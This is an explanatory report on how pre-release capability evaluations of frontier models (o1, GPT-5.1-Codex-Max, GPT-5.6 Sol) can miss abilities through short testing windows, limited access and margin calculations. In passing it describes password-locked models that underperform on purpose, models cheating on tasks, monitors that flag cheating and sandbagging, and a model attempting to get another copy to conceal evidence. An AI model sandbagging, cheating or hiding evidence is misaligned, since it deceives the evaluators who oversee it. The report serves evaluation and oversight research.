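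A lock can also be harder to detect than underperformance that arises naturally. Cedar had learned to underperform by reflex. A model that had to decide when to do badly might reveal this in its written reasoning, which evaluators already read. But such a model might also adapt to elicitation attempts, which a simple password lock doesn't do. None of these experiments locked a leading commercial model, and the largest locked models had 70 billion parameters.

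The experiments also cover only part of the elicitation gap. A locked model can already do the task if it gets the right prompt, and most of the tests had short, checkable answers. An agent may fail because its scaffold cuts off the output of its commands or because its budget runs out after an hour's work. Fine-tuning on a demonstration wouldn't measure how much an agent would gain from better tools or more tokens. An evaluator could therefore recover 100% of a locked ability and still miss a large part of what the same model could do in a good scaffold.

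Fine-tuning is also difficult to use in real tests. People may be unable to write good demonstrations of tasks that exceed human ability, and training on another model's examples may disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it requires a reliable way to judge results and some early successes to reward.

Outside evaluators also need permission to train the model, and METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. In the first phase of AISI's exercise, a capable team without training access did badly against a model built to mislead it. A developer could run the fine-tuning for the evaluator, but the evaluator would have to hand over examples of its test tasks and trust the developer to do the work properly. This might be adequate for finding ordinary underelicitation, but it would offer little protection against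 a developer who had deliberately hidden the ability.

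## Case reports of testing in the weeks before a release

Outside evaluators often get a new model shortly before its release. METR's guidelines allow a month for elicitation alone, yet in the cases with published dates, evaluators had between a few days and two weeks for the whole test. In that time they had to connect the model, repair the harness, tune the agent, run long tasks and read the results. Sometimes the developer replaced the model before the evaluators had finished.

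### What a short window does to each step

Suppose an evaluator has ten working days. The plan is invented, but the problems all come up in real tests.

| Working day | Step | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connect the model to the harness | The model expects tool commands in a format the evaluator doesn't know |
| 2–3 | Run the development set and repair faults | Some faults appear only in long runs |
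| 4–5 | Tune the prompts and scaffold | Each change needs another run to show whether it helped |
| 6–8 | Run the full test | The developer's service is slow or limits the number of requests |
| 9 | Read transcripts | There are far more than the team can read |
| 10 | Write the report | The developer announces a new checkpoint |

Long tasks can easily exceed the time allotted to them. If the suite has 30 long tasks, each attempted six times for 12 hours, and the developer's service can handle 20 attempts at once, the runs take 108 hours, or four and a half days, when the plan allows three days. Three attempts per task would take about 60 hours. But an agent that solves a task on one attempt in five would then fail all three attempts about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time with six attempts.

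Reading transcripts is also slow. At 20 minutes each, 400 transcripts would keep one person busy for more than three weeks, so evaluators read a sample or use a model to pick out suspicious runs. If they discover a broken task on the ninth day, they have no time to fix and rerun it. A new checkpoint at that stage is worse because it puts every earlier result in doubt.

UK AISI tries to do as much work as possible before the testing window opens. It designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report in advance, so that staff can start testing as soon as they have the model. It can also write down its approach to elicitation, but it can't settle the final prompts, tools and settings until it sees how the new model behaves. The work that most affects underelicitation therefore still has to fit into the window.

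The institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", a model that is available earlier and similar enough to the one the developer will release. It says what counts as "similar enough" is an open scientific question. Differences between checkpoints can matter, as when a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished a cyber range that the earlier one couldn't. METR's time-horizon estimate for that model applies only to an early version.

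### o1-preview, September 2024

OpenAI's o1 models were the first it trained to reason at length before answering, and METR had trouble testing them from the start. According to the o1-preview edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It tested the models until 9 September, three days before OpenAI released o1-preview. METR therefore had two weeks with the early version, or ten working days excluding Labor Day, and six days with o1-preview.

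In a basic scaffold, both models struggled to use tools and respond to their output. They scored below the best public model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and correcting other people's work.

METR built a scaffold around those strengths, in which the o1 models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. With it, the agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in METR's basic scaffold. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they apparently fixed a problem specific to o1 rather than just improving agents in general.

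The improved score is partly due to the models that o1 was advising. This would be a problem when ranking models, but it matters less in a test for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker could combine the same models.

METR also tested o1-preview on seven difficult AI research tasks, and it made non-trivial progress on two. It performed somewhat worse than the best public model, but the comparison was imprecise because the developer's service ran at a different speed for o1-preview.

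METR concluded that neither model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated. However, it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities" because the models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small proportion seemed to reflect a fundamental limit of the model. METR expected more computation per task, or a little fine-tuning, to raise the scores further.

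Following METR's guidelines would have meant more tuning, but the access period seems to have ended first. An evaluator in this position can report what the agent did, but a low score gives little reassurance while each small improvement to the agent still raises it.

### o1, December 2024

OpenAI released the full o1 model on 5 December 2024. METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, and the December edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) summarises the findings. *Featured Research*, a list of METR's work, dates METR's own report to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the release.

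When METR tested o1 in a basic scaffold, it seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the basic scaffold, and about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR had previously found GPT-4o comparable to people who had 30 minutes.

Even after this work, METR estimated that around 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, including many where the agent used its tools incorrectly, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. The higher share could reflect fewer real failures rather than more missed ability. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-4o failed 60 of 100 runs and o1 failed 45, about 31 of GPT-4o's failures and 32 of o1's would be spurious, while real failures would fall from about 29 to 13.

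The 70% figure is still a strong reason not to treat the score as a ceiling, and METR said it did not do so. It also noted that o1 had succeeded at a task that METR had not seen any public model complete. The task required the agent to work out the hidden rules of a complex environment by experimenting.

OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats o1 had learned in training. This kind of underelicitation takes almost no effort to prevent. OpenAI could presumably have described the formats in a page or two of documentation, and METR might then have spent its time on harder problems.

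The American and British government institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI (2024), tested o1 together before its release and also found that it made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran preliminary tests on a development set, read the results, adjusted the prompts and environments, and ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they returned to the development set and then ran everything again.

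| Tester | Version of o1 | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Earlier checkpoint | Level with people who had two hours per task | Above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the basic scaffold |
| US AISI | Pre-release, without all safeguards | Solved 45% of 40 Cybench hacking tasks in ten attempts | Best other model: 35% |
| UK AISI | Pre-release, without all safeguards | Solved 79% of hacking tasks for a "technical non-expert" and 46% for an "apprentice" in ten attempts | Best other model: 90% and 46% |
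| OpenAI | Near-final, with safeguards | Solved 13% of professional-level hacking tasks in 12 attempts | o1-preview: 16% |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they are comparable only within a row. A reader who saw only UK AISI's row or only OpenAI's would have thought that o1 was no better at hacking than o1-preview. OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores on its tests largely to o1 being worse at following instructions, a weakness that better prompts might have corrected.

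OpenAI's scores also caused confusion about which model had been tested. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes Roon, who works at OpenAI. Roon said OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the released version, which should be better than the checkpoint it tested. A checkpoint's score can therefore understate the released model's capabilities even if the evaluator fully elicited the checkpoint's capabilities.

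US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that users would probably discover techniques that improve the model's performance, and that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. They spent much less on computation than the cost of paying a person to do the tasks, whereas under METR's example protocol testers would spend at least twice that cost. On Cybench, they limited each attempt to 100 messages.

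The two institutes also warned that their error bars don't account for how the results might change with a different agent. By their formula, US AISI's 45% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, which reflects only the choice of tasks. Other experiments have found gaps of 20 points or more between two reasonable agents using the same model, so the published error bar may leave out the larger source of error.

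The institutes thought more time, more resources, a wider range of agents and monitoring of the model after release would allow clearer conclusions. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and one other American agency read transcripts for US AISI and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Their review helps in judging what a score means for real attacks, but it can't reveal an ability that the agent never showed.

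METR raised the issue of limited testing time again in April 2025, after testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time" and "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds". METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. It also said that testing before release was not enough on its own to manage the risk.

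### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model OpenAI made for coding, is the most detailed public account of a short test. METR wanted to know whether the model was a modest step beyond GPT-5. A larger jump might have brought OpenAI closer to systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold, or that can keep themselves running outside anyone's control. METR published this timeline:

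| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | OpenAI gives METR an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | OpenAI adds a version with visible reasoning; METR sends OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company |
| 7 November | OpenAI supplies another checkpoint, also with a version that shows its reasoning |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI tells METR to treat the checkpoint of 7 November as final |
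| 12 November | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR published the final report on 19 November. Unless the report says that a result comes from an early checkpoint, METR collected that result after the warning about the bug. METR so had about two days to produce the main results for its draft, and up to five more days before publication.

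METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement. It was probably able to repeat the work so quickly because it had spent the previous week getting almost the same model to run. The earlier checkpoints served as the kind of proxy that UK AISI proposed, though this seems to have been unplanned.

Manual work is harder to repeat in two days. METR read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint to look for broken tasks. It also gave the model two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. Three of the five attempts at each project came from an early checkpoint. All ten attempts failed, as GPT-5's had, but one attempt at a program for stargazers got noticeably further than GPT-5 had.

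METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model (95% confidence interval: 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 80% horizons were also close, at about 30 minutes for the new model and 26 for GPT-5. METR then checked several reasons the 50% estimate could be far too low.

### How much the checks changed the score

| Treatment | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
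|---|---|---|
| Main result: all tasks, with cheating counted as failure | 2h42m | 1h15m to 5h50m |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3h28m | Not given |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3h48m | Upper end about 10 hours |
| Without the faulty tasks, and with cheating counted as success | About 5h15m | 2h to 17h24m |

The seven faulty tasks either had ambiguous instructions or relied on tools the agent lacked. Leaving them out raised the horizon by 28% and GPT-5's by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR called the procedure highly biased because METR had looked for faults only in failed runs. It expected removing other spurious failures to raise the horizon a little more.

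METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff judged that 14 of those were real cheating. Reading only the flagged runs makes a check like this possible in a few days. At 20 minutes each, 27 transcripts take nine hours to read, and all 385 would take 128 hours. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, so if it worked as well on this one, it missed about one case.

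Those 14 runs were only about 4% of the total, but counting them as successes raised the horizon by about 40%. Making both changes nearly doubled it. METR considered the cheating unambiguous and kept the lower figure as its main result, which seems right for an estimate of what the model can do without cheating. It judged that even 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning. Including the higher figure makes the report more convincing, because readers can see that the conclusion holds under a less favourable treatment of the data.

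METR also checked whether its tasks were hard enough to measure a better model. It scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Using the best result on each task favors lucky runs and may include some cheating, so no real agent should be expected to match this horizon. But it suggests that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have scored higher on these tasks if it had been more capable.

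Two other scaffolds did worse than METR's own. With OpenAI's Codex, which one might have expected to suit the model best, the model's estimated horizon was below one hour. A simple scaffold with context compaction also seemed to do worse than the main one, though METR had spent much less time improving it. For technical reasons, METR couldn't run either scaffold on exactly the same tasks as the main test, and it called the findings preliminary. METR later compared Codex with its own Triframe scaffold, using GPT-5, and again found no sign that Codex was better for these tasks.

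These results are evidence against a simple mistake in the choice of scaffold. They are weaker evidence of what a carefully tuned scaffold could do, because METR tried only ready-made alternatives. METR thought another scaffold might produce a higher score, but that this probably wouldn't change its conclusions.

Each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens, the most METR had allowed in any evaluation. The limit was this high partly because OpenAI's interface gave METR no way to request several replies at once, so its scaffold used more tokens per action. The model generally made productive use of the budget, but gains beyond 5 million tokens were modest. Some of the last gains may have come from a reminder to submit an answer when tokens were running low. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain a low score for this model on these tasks.

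The check for sandbagging was weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. Its monitor flagged seven runs, but human reviewers found that all seven were false alarms. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in the time-horizon suite. The rest came from scenarios about misconduct and sabotage. Finding nothing in 31 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, even if the reviewers missed nothing. The versions with visible reasoning also lacked "zero data retention", a guarantee that the developer will not store what the evaluator sends. This may be one reason METR didn't run its whole suite on them, since doing so would have exposed private tasks. METR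 said it would like to analyse the reasoning from all its main tests in future.

### Developer assurances in place of tests

METR could not test some of the assumptions behind its conclusion at all, so it asked OpenAI about them. METR summarises the answers, which it calls developer assurances:

| Question | OpenAI's assurance |
|---|---|
| Could training have taught the model to hide its abilities or reasoning? | OpenAI did not artificially suppress the relevant abilities, or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
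| Could the model be a sudden jump in ability? | The abilities METR measured fit the trend OpenAI expected from the increase in training computation |
| Did METR miss a better way to run the model? | OpenAI has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| Do OpenAI's own results disagree? | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's main results |
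| Could the model interfere with the evidence? | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight applies when it handles security |

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. OpenAI also shared confidential information about METR's projection for the following six months.

The assurance about elicitation techniques addresses the problem in the o1 test, when METR lacked information that OpenAI had. It is more useful than a few extra days of trial and error, because OpenAI's staff had worked with the model for longer. But the assurance covers only drastic improvements, and OpenAI might not consider a technique that raises the horizon by half to be one. OpenAI also can't share a technique that none of its staff has tried.

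The answers were also less useful because they arrived six days into the test, four days before the draft. If METR had learned of a better scaffold from them, it would have had only four days to install it, tune it and run the suite, while also dealing with the bug.

The larger weakness is that the assurances help least when a developer has deliberately hidden an ability, which is when an outside test is most needed. A developer will probably correct an honest mistake when asked, but one that is hiding an ability can give the same answers as one that isn't. METR had some evidence that didn't depend on the assurances, including its own impressions of the model, but the benchmark scores that supported its view came from OpenAI.

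OpenAI also had to approve the report, as it later did with the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it thought developers could reasonably check that a report does not reveal their secrets.

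### What more access would reveal

Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period. For example, an evaluator who can switch off refusals doesn't have to spend days finding prompts that get around them. UK AISI has asked developers for a "helpful-only" version of each model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It has also asked to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It wants regular discussions with the developer's own testers and a guarantee that the developer won't log its tests.

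Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's internal workings and some fine-tuning, and white-box access removes most of the remaining limits.

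| Kind of access | Level | How it helps with elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, or safeguards switched off | Black-box | Refusals no longer hide what the model can do |
| Raw reasoning | Black-box | Helps separate inability from refusal or deliberate underperformance |
| Probabilities of possible next tokens | Grey-box | Gives more precise estimates than counting sampled answers |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Grey-box | Can bring out hidden abilities |
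| Full view of internal activity, with custom training methods | White-box | Allows searches for abilities that questions and answers can miss |

Evaluators' access to models' reasoning has improved. OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, couldn't see o1's reasoning when testing it in 2024 and had to prompt the model for short summaries. A misbehaving model might leave out of such summaries exactly what the evaluator wants to know. A year later, METR could read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though only for a limited set of runs.

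In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, its raw reasoning and what METR calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up the model in Codex, which is the sort of help METR had lacked with o1. Even with this access, METR could not settle how to count the model's cheating, so it had no reliable time horizon for the model.

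All the model access that METR lists for GPT-5.6 Sol was still black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definitions. METR's list does not include the ability to fine-tune, which would count as the next level up and which helped most against password-locked models.

### The time developers allow, and their reasons

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took nine weekdays from first access to the draft report. Only three of those remained when the warning about the bug came, counting the day of the warning.

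Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators can often find only obvious problems in one to three weeks. In that time, evaluators can use existing prompts and public benchmarks, but they usually can't build a new scaffold or repeat a failed test. More time can also prevent overestimates, because evaluators can run more tests and check surprising successes.

Developers have several reasons for keeping the window short and the access limited:

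- Someone has to supervise the evaluation, set up secure access and answer questions, and the people with the right experience are busy before a release.
- A fixed window of four weeks can delay the release itself.
- The model may change during those weeks, so a longer test may describe a version that nobody will use.
- A helpful-only model could assist a real cyberattack if an evaluator misused it.
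- Detailed outputs such as token probabilities can reveal the model's size and design. An evaluator who works with several companies might also carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage most of these problems with methods from other industries. A company can appoint one person to deal with evaluators, give evaluators accounts that expire, and let them use internal measurements through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. They concede that some of the newer privacy tools are still too slow or awkward to use reliably at scale.

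The objection about changing models is sound, as the confusion over o1 shows, but it is a reason to give evaluators an early checkpoint and then time to repeat the main tests on the final model. The testing of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that this can work even in difficult circumstances. The security objection is strongest against giving evaluators white-box access. It is much weaker against sharing a description of the model's tool format, which the developer may soon publish anyway.

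In December 2024, OpenAI offered a different defence, saying that its own tests were a lower bound because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its partners had seen. It therefore considered it important to release models in stages and watch how people use them. This is a sensible way to learn what a short test missed, but it exposes the public to any dangerous ability before anyone has measured it, and the developer can't withdraw a model that someone has already stolen.

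Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside evaluators more access when a release is a larger advance. Evaluators would get only black-box access and basic information for minor updates, grey-box access for large improvements, and white-box access for a step change in ability. This requires the developer to estimate how capable a model is before deciding how thoroughly outsiders may test it. If the developer has underelicited the model, it may class a large improvement as a minor update and give the least access to the evaluators who could correct the mistake.

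### Assessments that look inside the company

Some of METR's recent work isn't tied to a single release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It covers 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, about nine weeks after that period ended. That process is too slow to inform a release decision due within days, but it gives evaluators time to ask questions they would have to skip in a two-week test.

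In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that it needed to know whether training was making models better behaved or only better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It thought a traditional pre-release test could not establish this, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents.

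METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but it objected to the strength of the reasoning in multiple places. A reviewer can tell from such a report that a conclusion doesn't follow from the tests, but would also need to run the model to find out what it could have achieved with a better scaffold.

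Internal access could still help with underelicitation, because a company's engineers may use a model for weeks before release, with better tools than an outsider can assemble in a few days. Records of that use would show successes that a short test missed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share evidence on incidents inside the company, whether agents there could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR also lists a second assessment of this kind for August to October 2026. It has kept testing individual models, and on 22 September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, made in partnership with the developer.

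## Calculated allowances for ability that testing missed

An evaluator who runs out of time to tune an agent can instead add a calculated margin to its score to account for the improvement that further elicitation would bring. This takes almost no work, but its accuracy depends on the evidence for the margin's size, and that evidence is limited.

### The margin in METR's 2024 protocol

In METR's example protocol, the evaluator measures the agent's time horizon, raises it by a margin and compares the result with thresholds the developer chose in advance. According to METR (2024), the margin should cover improvements by the developer before the next round of tests and those by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model's weights.

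The right size for the margin therefore depends on what the developer plans to do. If the model stays on the company's servers and the next test is six months away, the margin has to cover six months of further elicitation. A company about to train a larger successor has to consider whether it will be safe to hold that successor's weights, so METR would also allow for the extra training computation. If a company publishes the weights, the margin has to cover fine-tuning by outsiders, which can continue indefinitely.

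METR hoped to set the adjustment by measuring how the horizon rises with elicitation effort. Suppose an agent's horizon is 30 minutes after a team has tuned it for one week, 36 minutes after two weeks and 43 minutes after four. Each doubling of effort multiplies the horizon by 1.2, so if the pattern continued, 26 weeks would bring it to about 70 minutes. If the model had to stay below one hour to pass, it would pass on its measured score but fail after the adjustment.

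METR had no such curve in 2024 and offered its GPT-4 experiments as a rough guide. In those experiments, METR's scaffolds raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which corresponds to a horizon about 1.4 times as long if b = 1 in the time-horizon formula. METR did not recommend a margin, and the only threshold it recommended was the very conservative one-hour bound. That bound already allows for a successor with up to four times the effective compute, so an evaluator who also raised the score before comparing it with one hour would be making much of the same allowance twice.

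METR also gave a reason why a modest margin might be enough. If a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make a difficult improvement easy. Longer testing helps find missed tricks, but it can't include tools that don't exist yet, so some margin would be necessary even after perfect elicitation with today's methods.

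### Compute-equivalent gain

An evaluator can't carry an eight-point gain from one test over to another, because a point is worth more on some tests than on others. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If an enhancement gives a model trained with compute C the score that an unenhanced model would need k times C to reach, the gain is k:

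enhanced score at C = ordinary score at k × C

On a test where scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement that adds 7 points matches a 10^(7/10)-fold increase in training compute, a gain of about 5. If scores rise by 20 points per tenfold increase, the same 7 points give a gain of only 10^(7/20), or about 2.2. A high gain can therefore mean that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training does little for the task. In an extreme case, a model without internet access can't look up today's share prices however much it is trained, so a web browser has an infinite gain on that task.

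Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than their own experiments, to estimate the gains from five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the gains were equivalent to using more than five times the training compute, and some to using more than 20 times. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times.

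The enhancements were also cheap, with a one-off cost that was always less than 10% of the original training cost and often less than 0.1%, according to Epoch AI. Most did not raise the cost of running the model, but a few raised it as much as a hundredfold. Many people who could never afford to train a leading model could therefore improve one. The summary proposes a "safety buffer", under which a developer would restrict a model that isn't yet dangerous if later enhancements were likely to make it so.

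These estimates are from 2023, and developers have since built many of the same improvements into their models. A new model is usually already trained to use tools and to reason before it answers, so an evaluator who added the 2023 margin to its score would count some gains twice. However, models now make much better use of long runs and large token budgets, which could produce gains that were impossible to observe in the 2023 study.

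The range of five to twenty times that UK AISI cited in July 2025 matches the one at the top of Epoch AI's summary, so it probably comes from the same evidence.

AISI also thinks elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to help forecast what later models will be able to do. If a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and developers will take two years to increase effective training compute tenfold, today's model with that scaffold should perform roughly as well as a model without it two years from now. This would underestimate a future model with an equally good scaffold.

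Eli and Joel tried to use the 2023 estimates to forecast how quickly enhancements improve a model whose weights have been published or stolen. They did this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment. They produced very rough rates, warned that their work involved a good deal of guesswork, and concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how enhancements combine, and direct measurements on dangerous tasks instead of an average over tasks in general.

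### Why gains on different tasks do not multiply

Davidson and colleagues found that different enhancements help with different tasks, so their gains can't always be multiplied. Suppose a browser improves an agent's score on a test of factual research as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, and a planning prompt does the same on a test of programming. It would be clearly wrong to conclude that the two together are equivalent to 25 times the compute, and that figure may not describe the agent's performance on any task.

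Multiplying gains can also give the wrong result within a single test. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The browser and the planning prompt each fix 7 failures, so each is equivalent to about 5 times the compute (10^(7/10)). But 5 of the failures they fix are the same, so together they fix 9, which is equivalent to about 8 times the compute (10^(9/10)). Multiplying the two gains would give 25 times, the equivalent of fixing 14 failures.

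Multiplying separately measured gains can also underestimate the combined gain. A larger token budget may do nothing for an agent that stops when its context is full, and context compaction may do nothing for an agent with a small budget. Each change alone then multiplies performance by 1, so the product is 1, but together they could let the agent finish tasks that take many hours. An evaluator who wants a figure for several enhancements has to test them together.

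Even with a sound value of k, an evaluator could not set a margin on a time horizon without knowing how much longer the horizon becomes when training compute rises fivefold. In 2024, METR listed that relationship as something it still wanted to measure.

### METR's six-month projection

By November 2025, METR was using another kind of allowance. In its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months if the trend of recent years continued, and considered whether models that capable would be dangerous. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 had considered further development no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR came to regard this as circular because it assumed a limit on the progress being assessed. Using a period of calendar time instead avoids this problem.

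The calculation has three steps:

1. METR resamples its data by a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws groups of related tasks at random, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. Every sample yields its own horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its own growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. For each sample, METR extends the growth from a starting point 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use by then.
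3. For every future date, METR takes the 97.5th percentile of the projections, so that only 2.5% of the samples give a longer horizon.

For one sample with a starting horizon h and a doubling time of D days, the projection t days after release is

horizon = h × 2^((t + 60)/D)

This extrapolation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound. It had chosen the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything about internal models. OpenAI later shared confidential information that METR says supports the bound, but readers can't check this.

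A simplified version shows where the number comes from. These are the formula's results for mid-April, counting from METR's publication of the report on 19 November:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2h42m (METR's main estimate) | About 5 hours | About 9 hours |
| 5h50m (top of METR's confidence interval) | About 11 hours | About 19 hours |

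METR's original paper discussed both growth rates. The slower rate covers the whole period since 2019, and the faster one covers recent models. The 13h25m figure is well above what either rate gives when applied to the main estimate. Even the least favourable combination here is just under 20 hours.

The bootstrap allows for luck in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for poor elicitation, because resampling the same runs gives no information about how a better agent would have done. If METR had underelicited every model in the trend by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right, but every horizon would be too short by that factor. The gap between 13h25m and 20 hours allows for a factor of about 1.5.

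In METR's own checks on the model, leaving out seven faulty tasks lengthened the time horizon by 28%. The same percentage increase would raise the projection to about 17 hours. Leaving out those tasks and also counting cheating as success nearly doubled the horizon, which would raise the projection to about 26 hours. METR had good reason not to count the cheating, but an elicitation gap that large would eliminate the margin. The growth rate would also be too low if a poor setup holds back newer models more than older ones, as AISI found with small token budgets in its hacking tests.

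METR was cautious about the method. It had been making projections for only about eight months, and it said an exceptional breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend.

### The projection against later results

METR's later measurements allow a rough check:

| Model | Developer | METR's result published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4 February 2026 | About 6 hours |
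| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 20 February 2026 | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10 April 2026 | About 5.7 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June 2026 | 11.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 20 February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | 8 May 2026 | 16 hours or more |

Cheating counts as failure in the figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from an AI-generated article by Smith, which is a weak source.

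The bound held for the OpenAI models that METR had measured by April. Their horizons were less than half of 13h25m and near the lower end of the range that the simplified calculation gives for METR's main estimate. These models don't include the recent GPT-5.5, for which METR still hadn't published a horizon when it added Mythos Preview in May.

The later results also come from a different test. METR made its projection with the original suite of 170 tasks, and in January 2026 it moved to one with 228. METR reports that the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's by 11%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. Depending on which of these changes one applies, 13h25m on the old scale corresponds to between 12 and 21 hours on the new one. The OpenAI results are below that range, which strengthens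 the conclusion.

The 60-day shift was meant to account for models OpenAI was using internally, and published models can't establish what those were. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol came 60 days after 27 April, so by METR's own allowance, OpenAI could have had a similar model internally within the projection's period. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours would still fall under the bound, but METR (2026) did not consider that figure robust, and its estimates that treat cheating differently are far longer. The check is therefore inconclusive for the most capable model OpenAI might have had by April.

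Anthropic's models came much closer to the projected bound. In February, the bound would have been roughly 9.5 to 11 hours on the old scale, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the new one. Mythos Preview passed 13h25m within the six months. It may also have passed the converted bound, but METR can't measure reliably above 16 hours. METR based its projection on OpenAI's record and applied it only to OpenAI, so neither result refutes it. A government that had used the projection as a margin for the whole industry would have had little or no margin left by May.

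The comparison is also less exact than the hours and minutes imply. METR (2026) estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone, mainly because the model did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Errors in the estimated human times could have inflated its horizon by another 25–40%. In a note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon work's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

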